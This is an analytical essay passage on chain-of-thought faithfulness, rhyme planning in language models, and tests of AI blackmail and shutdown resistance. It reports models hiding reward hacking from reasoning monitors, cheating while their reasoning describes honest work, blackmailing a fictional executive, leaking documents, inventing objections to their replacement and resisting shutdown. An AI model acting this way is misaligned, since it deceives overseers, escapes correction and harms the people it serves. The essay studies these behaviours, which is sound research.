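These descriptions of the transcripts come from reading them, not from counting false statements, but one measurement fits them. After preference optimization, reasoning before answering made hardly any difference to how likely the model was to follow a hint, whereas at every other stage it made the model much less likely to do so. We would expect this if the reasoning mostly justified an answer the model had already chosen. Dhoot and colleagues don't claim that other models develop in the same way.

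### Pressure on the record

In October 2026 Google reported an accident that shows how training can make a chain of thought less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking ended up applying to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected outputs.

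*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs of hacking track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The vocabulary of hacking fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model wrote less about each shortcut. Anyone who judged the run by that vocabulary alone would have thought the penalty was working.

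If training penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. If the shortcut still earns a high score, training will favor the second option.

Google has better evidence for this origin claim than Lindsey and colleagues had for theirs about Haiku's schoolbook explanation, because it could compare two training runs. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the claim that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others. Baker and colleagues had warned in 2025 of the same general problem, that training against a monitor of the reasoning can hide a behavior without removing it.

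Readers of a model's chain of thought need to know whether training penalized the model for writing certain things. If developers have penalized it for writing about shortcuts, the lack of any mention of them is poor evidence that it took none, though an admission that appears despite the penalty is still informative. Similarly, a historian can infer little about morale from a lack of complaints in soldiers' letters if a military censor read them first, even if everything left in the letters is sincere.

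The pressure doesn't have to be aimed at the reasoning. Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open-weight models on tasks that they could cheat at. In some runs the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point:

$$\text{training score} = r - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

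Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the current model and the original model assign to text, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, a model learned to cheat while its chain of thought described really solving the problem. This was worse than leaving the cheating out, because the reasoning gave a false account of what the model was doing. The model may have learned to do this because the original model would have written an honest-looking solution, so imitating one adds almost no penalty, while openly discussing cheating would add more.

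### When the answer needs the text

A model doesn't need written reasoning to follow a hint like "I keep coming back to C." *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning is much more trustworthy when the task is too hard to do without it. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before it has to output something. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back in and continue from there. When a task has too many steps for one pass, the model therefore has to write some of them down.

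To test the argument, Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini models simple hints, which stated a wrong answer outright, and complex hints, which gave a rule the model had to compute to find the wrong answer. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. With complex hints, they chose the hinted answer only about as often as they would have by chance, and when they did follow one, they often worked through the rule in writing.

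Dhoot and colleagues got broadly the same result with their eleven models. Most of them silently followed complex hints at a rate near the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always openly. GPT-5.5's $\Delta$ fell from 0.38 for simple hints to 0.05 for complex ones. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, though the researchers gave it a different type of complex hint from the other models. The difference between simple and complex hints was also small or absent in gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron3-120B and OLMo 3 32B, partly because some of these models rarely followed even simple hints silently.

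Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. Dhoot and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{necessity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{with reasoning}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{answering at once}}$$

for five types of hint at three levels of difficulty. Most of the models needed to write out a multiplication of large numbers to get it right. Opus 4.8 hardly did, with a necessity of at most 0.12, and GPT-5.5 fell in between, at 0.44 to 0.56. Most models could solve the logic puzzles at once, but gpt-oss-120b could not. A developer can't assume that a task which forces one model to show its work will do the same to another.

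Models mostly mentioned the hints they followed, even when they could decode them in a single pass. No combination of model and hint type had a rate of following hints without mentioning them above 30%, including those where writing was unnecessary. This helps anyone reading the reasoning today, but it weakens the argument from necessity, because some of the openness evidently comes from habit. Nobody had told these models to conceal anything, and the Google run shows how easily training can change such a habit.

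The experiment also can't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't decode the hint or because reasoning at length made it less inclined to use it. If the second is true, the low rate of silent following is weak evidence about what a model could hide if it tried. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* disputes the reassuring conclusion more directly.

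The argument from necessity also applies to only part of the chain of thought. A model that must compute a rule to find the hinted answer has to write down the computation, but not why it decided to use the hint. That decision may take no more steps than following a simple hint such as "I keep coming back to C." The argument therefore gives good grounds for trusting the worked arithmetic in a chain of thought, but much weaker grounds for trusting what it includes or omits about the model's reasons.

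Fewer tasks may now force a model to write out its reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a paper asking developers to report such changes.

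## Planning a rhyme and what a higher-level account adds

A model may write a rhyming couplet without showing any reasoning, so a reader cannot tell whether it chose the rhyme before starting the second line or only when it reached the end. Tracing Haiku's computation had counted against a plausible explanation of how it adds, but for its poetry, tracing supported an explanation that the researchers had expected to refute.

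Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." According to Anthropic's summary, the team had set out to show that Haiku did not plan ahead. They guessed that it wrote without much forethought until the end of the line, where two parallel paths, one for meaning and one for rhyme, would determine the last word.

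### Features at the line break

In the attribution graph for "rabbit", however, important parts of the circuit were at the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features there for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later promoted the final word. They also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features that are active before comparisons.

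When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" and dropped the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". When they injected a "green" feature taken from another poem, Haiku wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also steered toward "green" at each position in turn, and the ending changed only when they steered at the line break.

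They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." After one about falling rain, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare." The researchers list this second line among their successes, although it ends with "hare" instead of "rabbit".

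Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may have improvised the others, or the network they trained to imitate Haiku may have lacked the right features. We can't tell which from the 70% figure, because a model could follow an inserted ending without normally planning one itself.

### From rabbit to mouse

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates activations into prose and back. The prose for the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", translated the original and edited prose back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activations there. One of the resulting lines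 was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked about half the time. Once the added pattern was at least half the size of the original activation, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. Some lines were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation instead of adding to it did not change what Opus wrote. In Haiku, however, replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that their tool reconstructs it imperfectly.

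A random disturbance would be unlikely to change the ending from "rabbit" to "mouse", so the successes are good evidence that the activations at the line break influence the ending. They are weaker evidence that Opus writes toward a word it has already picked. The muddled lines suggest that a strong intervention sometimes forces the word in without making the rest of the line fit it.

### The square peg

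Someone who already has the circuit might wonder why anybody would still say that Haiku chose the rhyme first and wrote toward it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a general answer in 1975, with an example that Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, sets out and criticizes. A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its sides are short enough for the first and its diagonal is too long for the second:

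$$\tfrac{15}{16} < 1, \qquad \tfrac{15}{16}\sqrt{2} \approx 1.33 > 1$$

Putnam thought this explains the result and that a description of every particle in the peg and the board would not, because it would bury the relevant facts in irrelevant ones. He held that more general explanations are better, and approvingly quoted Alan Garfinkel's remark that a good explanation is "invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions". A brass peg of the same size would behave the same way, though its particles would all be different, but filing the peg's corners round would let it through the round hole. The lesson is to describe a cause at the level where changing it changes the result.

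For the couplet, that level is "Haiku had 'rabbit' ready as the ending", which identifies the difference that matters. The same description applies to Opus, a different network with different activations. A list of every activation at the line break is too detailed, since many of those numbers could presumably have been slightly different without affecting the ending. "Haiku had some ending ready" is too vague, because it would also have been true if the ending had been "habit", and Haiku would then have written a different line.

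Calling the "rabbit" features part of a plan adds information that their label lacks: they are active before the line begins and affect the words leading up to its end. Someone who read only the label might think the features were responding to the word "rabbit" in the text. The "green" feature, for example, is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, likewise found that planning features in the open-weight Qwen-3 models seem simply to represent the planned word, whether or not anything is being planned.

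Sober rejects Putnam's claim that the particles explain nothing, because an explanation with more detail than the listener wants is still an explanation. He compares the particle explanation with the suggestion that the peg fits because it is green. The peg would still have gone through if it had been another color, or if its particles had been different but its dimensions the same. A test based only on whether the result would have changed therefore treats color and particles alike, even though the particles give the peg its dimensions and the color doesn't affect whether it fits. Sober also points out that scientists who ask why smoking causes cancer look for the harmful ingredients in the smoke, and that their work would still be relevant if those ingredients varied between cigarettes.

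I think Sober is right about this, and the Opus results show why it matters. The story about planning does not explain why replacing an activation worked in Haiku but failed in Opus. To find out, researchers would have to trace the layers and positions through which the ending has its effect.

### Patterns with noise in them

If both levels explain, there is still the worry that the higher one is only a convenient way of talking. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test. He printed frames of 900 dots in a repeating pattern, ten black and then ten white, and had a program corrupt some of the dots at random. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message can give the pattern and list the exceptions. If a fraction $p$ of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about

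$$900\left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]\ \text{bits}$$

This comes to about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 when 25% are. At 50% it reaches the full 900, so using the pattern no longer saves any bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found it.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off, to extend the idea to minds. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. A large enough arrangement of cells, perhaps ten trillion, could work as a computer and play chess. An observer could predict it without error by applying the rule to every cell, or could work out a good chess move and bet that the cells will come to represent it. The second method is far quicker but can be wrong. It uses what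 he calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and goals.

"It chose the rhyme first and wrote toward it" works in the same way. One sentence stands in for features that represent sounds, candidate words and comparisons. It also predicts that injecting an untried word will change both the ending and the words leading up to it. These predictions fail in about 30% of the Haiku injections and about half of the Opus ones. Dennett considers such errors worth accepting in many cases. He imagines two gamblers betting on the same data, one using a simple pattern with a high error rate, the other using a complicated pattern that predicts some of what the first treats as noise. Both can get rich, and which pattern is preferable depends on how much the errors cost and how much work the better predictions take.

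The rhyme story also lets a reader predict new cases, which separates it from the kind of story Velleman worried about, one that merely satisfies its audience. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes understanding as a grasp of connections that lets someone cope with new circumstances and judge what would happen if things were different. A reader who knows the rhyme story can do this, and can also see "hunger", "like" and "starving" as steps toward one word, which is close to what Mink meant by grasping events together.

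### The same couplet without a plan

The finished poem could not have shown that the model planned its rhyme. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that pointed to a later word. Suppressing these features early had to remove that word and also change the next word and at least one word in between. They found no such features for this line. One group of features responded to sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and the features promoting "habit" mattered only at the final word. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find something similar in Haiku.

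An observer who treated both models as planners could predict that both would rhyme, so the pattern looks equally real in each if we judge by outputs alone. Dennett allows this because he thinks behavior can follow an orderly pattern without a matching orderly process inside. His opponent Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behavior also appears as structures in the brain. Whatever the right view of beliefs, Fodor's demand is reasonable here, because the claim that a model chose the rhyme *first* is about when something happened inside it, and only examining its internals can confirm that.

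In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) argue that planning is much more widespread. In 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they steered activations at the end of the first line from one rhyme toward another. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

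To check whether the middle of a line leads toward its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model supply the last word again. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. When lines had been steered toward a new rhyme, the models produced that rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for unsteered lines.

Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in Qwen-3 models. They count something as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the text before it so that the word fits. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters met the first condition, since steering the rhyme features often changed the rhyme. But the lines written under steering did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original lines did. Their test left the first line in place and continued steering while the model produced the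 last word. Either influence could have hidden a weak effect from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so theirs is the better test of whether those words make the rhyme more likely.

It is more doubtful that these models *chose* a rhyme in advance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, swapped activations between couplets with different rhymes. Swapping them at the line break made Gemma-3-27B use the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, and they traced most of this effect to five attention heads. The same swap did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although a probe could recover information about the rhyme there. These two models relied throughout on the last word of the first line. Changing that word's activations is much like changing the word in the prompt from "pain" to "fright", so the resulting change of rhyme can be explained without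 a plan. The claim that a model writes toward its rhyme therefore applies to more models than the claim that it picks a word in advance.

### What else a plan would involve

Hanna and Ameisen warn against applying the label "planning" too broadly. Even their strict definition leaves out much that people may infer from the word, such as that the planner compared the plan with alternatives, that the plan serves some further aim, and that the planner will keep to it if something gets in the way. The experiments on Claude models tested only some of these implications.

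| What "plan" may imply | Evidence from the Claude experiments |
|---|---|
| The ending is represented before the line begins | Yes, in about half of the Haiku poems |
| This representation affects the ending | Yes, though steering often failed, especially in Opus |
| It affects the words in between | Yes, in Haiku's "rabbit" line and others |
| There is more than one candidate | Yes, "rabbit" and "habit" |
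| The model compares the candidates | No direct test |
| The ending serves an aim of rhyming | Unclear, since Haiku also wrote toward "green" |
| The model keeps to the ending despite obstacles | No test |

Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as "considering multiple alternatives". Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and Haiku ended the line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". This shows that Haiku had a fallback, but it could have used one without comparing the two words. Researchers could look for a comparison by changing the first line so that "habit" made better sense, then checking whether the relative activation of the two words shifted at the line break.

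The "green" lines raise some doubt about whether Haiku was aiming to rhyme. A poet who wanted a rhyme would probably discard "green" if it came to mind, whereas Haiku built a line around it. But the injection may have been strong enough to override any check Haiku would normally make, so the lines are weak evidence that it had no such aim.

Persistence would be easier to test. Researchers could write the first half of the second line in words that lead away from "rabbit" and see whether Haiku still ended the line with it. The planning features are active only at the line break, but this does not rule out persistence, because the model can still use information stored there when it writes later words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, though these heads made a significant difference only at certain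 points, usually late in the line. So the information remains available, but nobody has shown that the model would use it to reach the planned word after being led away from it.

A defender of the word "plan" can reply that people often mean very little by it. A songwriter who thinks of "rabbit" and builds a line to reach it has planned her rhyme, even if she never considered another word and would have dropped this one at the first difficulty. That seems fair for a couplet, though "had 'rabbit' ready and wrote toward it" is still safer than "chose 'rabbit'" because it doesn't suggest a comparison with other words. The evidence also covers only a very short stretch of text. Hanna and Ameisen study planning that a model doesn't write out, partly because a model might use it to pursue a hidden goal, but even in their largest Qwen-3 model, with 14 billion weights, they found planning several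 tokens ahead was rare.

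## Blackmail and shutdown tests and the dispute over motive

In 2025, Anthropic published simulations that led many people to attribute to models a much larger goal than reaching a planned rhyme a few words ahead. In the best-known simulation, Claude Opus 4 managed the email of a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal his extramarital affair unless he called off the shutdown. Anthropic summarized the result in one line, saying that the model had blackmailed a supervisor "to prevent being shut down".

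Those words are a claim about motive. Like Dray's account of Louis XIV, they show that an act made sense given an aim, but they don't show that the aim produced the act.

### Sixteen models under two pressures

The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an AI that could read the company's email and send messages without approval. In the main version, they used the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) to tell Alex to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace Alex that day with a model that shared it. They also revealed that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge, was having an affair. The researchers ruled out milder options by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody above him could be reached.

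This version combines a threat to the model with a conflict between its goal and the company's, so the researchers also tested each pressure alone. To test the threat alone, they gave Alex no goal and said the new model had the same priorities and performed better. To test the conflict alone, they assured Alex that it would not be shut down or restricted, and had an apparent rival company ask for confidential documents. The table gives results for five of the models, with 100 runs in each condition.

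| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking documents: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none blackmailed anyone. Only one leaked documents, and it did so in a single run. This is good evidence that the models would not have done these things without one of those pressures.

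The evidence for self-preservation is much less uniform. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80 runs when it had a goal to defend and in none when only its own replacement was at stake. Self-preservation cannot explain the leaks either, because leaking did not help the model keep its position. Opus 4's behavior fits self-preservation best, since it usually blackmailed even when its successor would have the same priorities.

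Even for that condition, Anthropic called it "unclear" how much of the behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, how much from faulty reasoning and how much from suspicion of the setup. Some models wrote that "self-preservation is critical", while others wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others wrote that the new model might not really have the same priorities, or that they distrusted Kyle because of the affair.

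The rates also depend on how the researchers built the scenario. They repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave more, so 96% is not an estimate of how often Opus 4 would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no case of this happening in real use. It acknowledged a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because it stands out in a short set of emails.

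In another experiment, the researchers told Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, it called the situation real 21.4% of the time and an evaluation 64.8% of the time. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation. Anthropic infers that more realistic scenarios might produce higher rates. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and it may have been more likely to call the situation real in runs where it was already heading toward blackmail. A model may also suspect a test without writing that it does.

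### Deleting one passage

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that the scenario was too bizarre to correspond to any real use of a model, and wrote three variants of the threat-only version that were more ordinary. In these, a company plans to switch one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3. nostalgebraist removed details that might give a model a legitimate reason to object, such as the rushed timetable and the staff's unprofessional behavior, and changed the surname of Kyle's mistress because Opus 4 kept guessing that she was related to the chief executive. One variant left out the affair.

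Opus 4 accepted the switch in only about half of 30 runs, ten for each variant. It used blackmail just once, but it often told other employees about the affair or invented technical reasons why the switch was unsafe. In its written reasoning, it almost always treated the switch as something like its own death. Nostalgebraist found these results more alarming than Anthropic's because the behavior was harder to defend as a reasonable response to suspicious people.

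One passage kept from the original system prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist deleted this passage from one variant and ran it ten more times, the self-preservation reasoning disappeared. Opus 4 either did nothing or emailed someone about possible problems, apparently to help the switch succeed. But deleting the same passage from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

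Ten runs are enough to show that the passage mattered in that variant. If Opus 4 would otherwise have resisted half the time, the chance of ten runs in a row without resistance would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.001$$

Ten runs are too few to show that resistance had fallen to zero. A model that still resisted in a quarter of runs would show no resistance in ten runs about 6% of the time.

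The result for the original scenario shows that blackmail did not require the passage. Something else in the emails, perhaps the deadline or Kyle's apparent untrustworthiness, was enough. Neither deletion shows which part of the original scenario was responsible.

The deletions also leave the motive open. The passage may have given Opus 4 the role of an agent with goals to protect, or it may have brought out a tendency that was already there. The result does count against the stronger claim that Opus 4 brings a fixed drive to survive into every conversation, because ten runs with the same news of its replacement showed no sign of one. It also means that Anthropic's threat-only condition isolates the threat less well than it appears to. Anthropic gave the model no goal in that condition but still told it to think about its ability to pursue its goals.

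According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers also suggested in March 2026 that earlier findings of blackmail and similar behavior came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the original goal.

### Shutdown before the task is done

A similar dispute concerns models that resist being shut down. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that they would be shut down before they could finish. Some models interfered with the shutdown, which looked to many people like a survival instinct.

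Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model was told that a shutdown might come and that it should comply, it did so immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, it mentioned in its reasoning a need to finish the task or save its progress. The user had told it to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more.

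The team then stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in every run when the team added that Gemini would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs under the same instructions. All three models also complied in every run when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

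A drive to survive should have made Gemini comply less often when it faced deletion and keep resisting after the math was done. Neither happened, and a drive to finish the task predicts both results. But Gemini's output often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, including in 89% of the runs where it received a warning and did not comply. If Gemini did not treat the threat as real, these tests can't show how it would respond to a real one.

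Clearer instructions were less reliable in Palisade's own tests. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate varied with the instruction's strength, clarity and position. To the researchers' surprise, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. When Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clearer wordings, they worked less well than the team's own, so part of the disagreement comes from exact phrasing.

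The two groups mostly agree about the motive. Both attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to finish tasks, and neither treats it as good evidence of a general will to survive. They disagree about the extent to which clearer instructions can remove the resistance.

Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. According to the instrumental convergence argument, almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a critic argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what this argument predicts. One of the investigators replied that explaining the results requires only a narrow tendency to resist shutdown when it would prevent the current task, which is different from a general tendency, produced by training, for the model to protect itself whatever the task.

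A developer who foresees a conflict between instructions can deal with the narrow tendency by stating which one takes priority, but a general tendency could appear in situations that no instruction covers.

The shutdown results do not settle the dispute over motive in the blackmail tests. Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs even when its successor would have the same priorities, which should have weakened any reason to survive in order to pursue a goal. When Anthropic changed the main version of the test by adding direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage, the rate fell only from 96% to 37%.

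### Changing who bears the cost

Asking models whether they want to survive would not help much, because developers may have trained them to say no. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent decisions instead. Each of their 1,000 scenarios compares a deployed system with a possible replacement that scores slightly better on benchmarks. A model decides each case twice using the same scores, once in the role of the deployed system and once as the candidate to replace it. If $\phi_i(R)$ is its decision in scenario $i$ when playing role $R$, its self-preservation rate over $N$ scenarios is

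$$\text{SPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\phi_i(\text{deployed}) = \text{keep} \;\text{ and }\; \phi_i(\text{candidate}) = \text{replace}\right]$$

A model that decided by the scores alone would get 0%. Most of the 23 models exceeded 40%. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast had the highest rate, 77.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, 3.5%. In the deployed role, models often raised drawbacks of switching that nobody had mentioned, then dismissed them when they played the candidate.

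The method avoids relying on stated motives, but "self-preservation" is only one possible interpretation of its results. The candidate isn't facing shutdown, so a model that argues for installing it isn't preserving anything. A model that always argued for its assigned side would score 100%. More reasoning also reduced the bias. Qwen3 8B's rate was 41.6% with reasoning and 85.6% without it. This fits a quick habit of siding with its role at least as well as it fits a motive to survive.

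Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, separated motives more directly. In their scenarios, a simulated person asks an AI agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. They counted any attempt by the agent to prevent, delay or reverse its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the reason. Self-preservation occurred in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

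In these episodes, agents cited their own fate 37% of the time, the task 30% and other people 19%. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenarios at a time. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of all episodes in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share citing the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the share citing the task fell by about half and the share citing the agent's own fate did not change. An agent's stated reason could still be wrong in any single episode, but overall the different reasons evidently correspond to different causes.

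Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who would be harmed. In two pairs, agents acted against a change more often when it would affect them (21% versus 7%, and 24% versus 5%). Other comparisons suggested motives other than survival. Agents told to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when that memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool as when it would remove the agents themselves (64% versus 51%). Someone who knew only that an agent had resisted its own removal could easily misjudge its motive.

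### Severe tests of a motive

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers need this kind of variation to find out what a model believes, wants or intends. They criticize attempts to settle such questions by finding an internal pattern that meets a list of criteria for a belief or desire.

One of Friedman and Duede's examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it as a basis for action. For the length of a trial, a defense lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. In court, either state would guide what she says. In other settings the two would affect her behavior differently, because belief follows the evidence, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish them.

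Friedman and Duede compare the problem to one in neuroscience, where critics of the focus on circuits have argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. A researcher first has to see birds flying and notice that they flap their wings. For language models, they recommend observing behavior while varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation. They also adopt the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

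By that standard, Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate is weak evidence of self-preservation, because a model defending its assigned goal or continuing the emails as a thriller could also have resorted to blackmail. Asking a model to shut down after it has finished its work is a more severe test, because a model whose only goal was to finish the task should comply. All three models in the Google DeepMind test complied.

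In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model made an ordinary mistake or knowingly pursued its own goal. They consider what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and, cautiously, what it wrote in its reasoning. They also compare its behavior across similar runs and altered versions of the scenario.

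Friedman and Duede accept that conclusions from behavior may not hold in untested contexts. A more serious problem is that a model that recognizes tests could behave well in all of them, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this, though examining its internals might. Still, a claim about a model's motive is largely a claim about what it would do if circumstances changed, so it is natural to start by changing them.

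### Where the blackmail came from

Evidence about a motive, however good, leaves the origin of the behavior unexplained. In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Anthropic's account of why Claude 4 models had blackmailed people. They considered three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behavior.
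2. Something Claude learned in other training, such as training for capabilities, had carried over badly.
3. Safety training had left gaps, so in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect.

They think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, whereas "Alex" acted on its own through email. They say Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by acting as an AI character might. They add that it "most likely" learned what to expect of AI characters from science fiction, much of which portrays AIs that behave worse than Anthropic wants Claude to.

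The account has two parts, a gap in safety training and a source for what filled it, and the evidence for the gap is better.

One experiment changed the AI's name in a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more under randomly chosen names than when the AI was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behavior partly to the character "Claude", and that the model drew on other expectations when it played another character. The result does not show that those expectations came from fiction, and the test did not involve blackmail.

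The researchers then tried to change the expectations. They trained a base model on AI-written documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. Others were stories about AIs behaving admirably, none of them written to address blackmail. The blackmail rate was 19% after training on a large set of these documents and stories, followed by some ordinary chat training, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

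Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the first two hypotheses. During further reinforcement learning, models became better behaved whether or not they had seen the new documents, which is hard to explain if that training was causing the problem. But this experiment used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it mainly tests the first hypothesis. It provides little evidence about the second, which is that training for other abilities caused the problem.

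### A remedy and a cause

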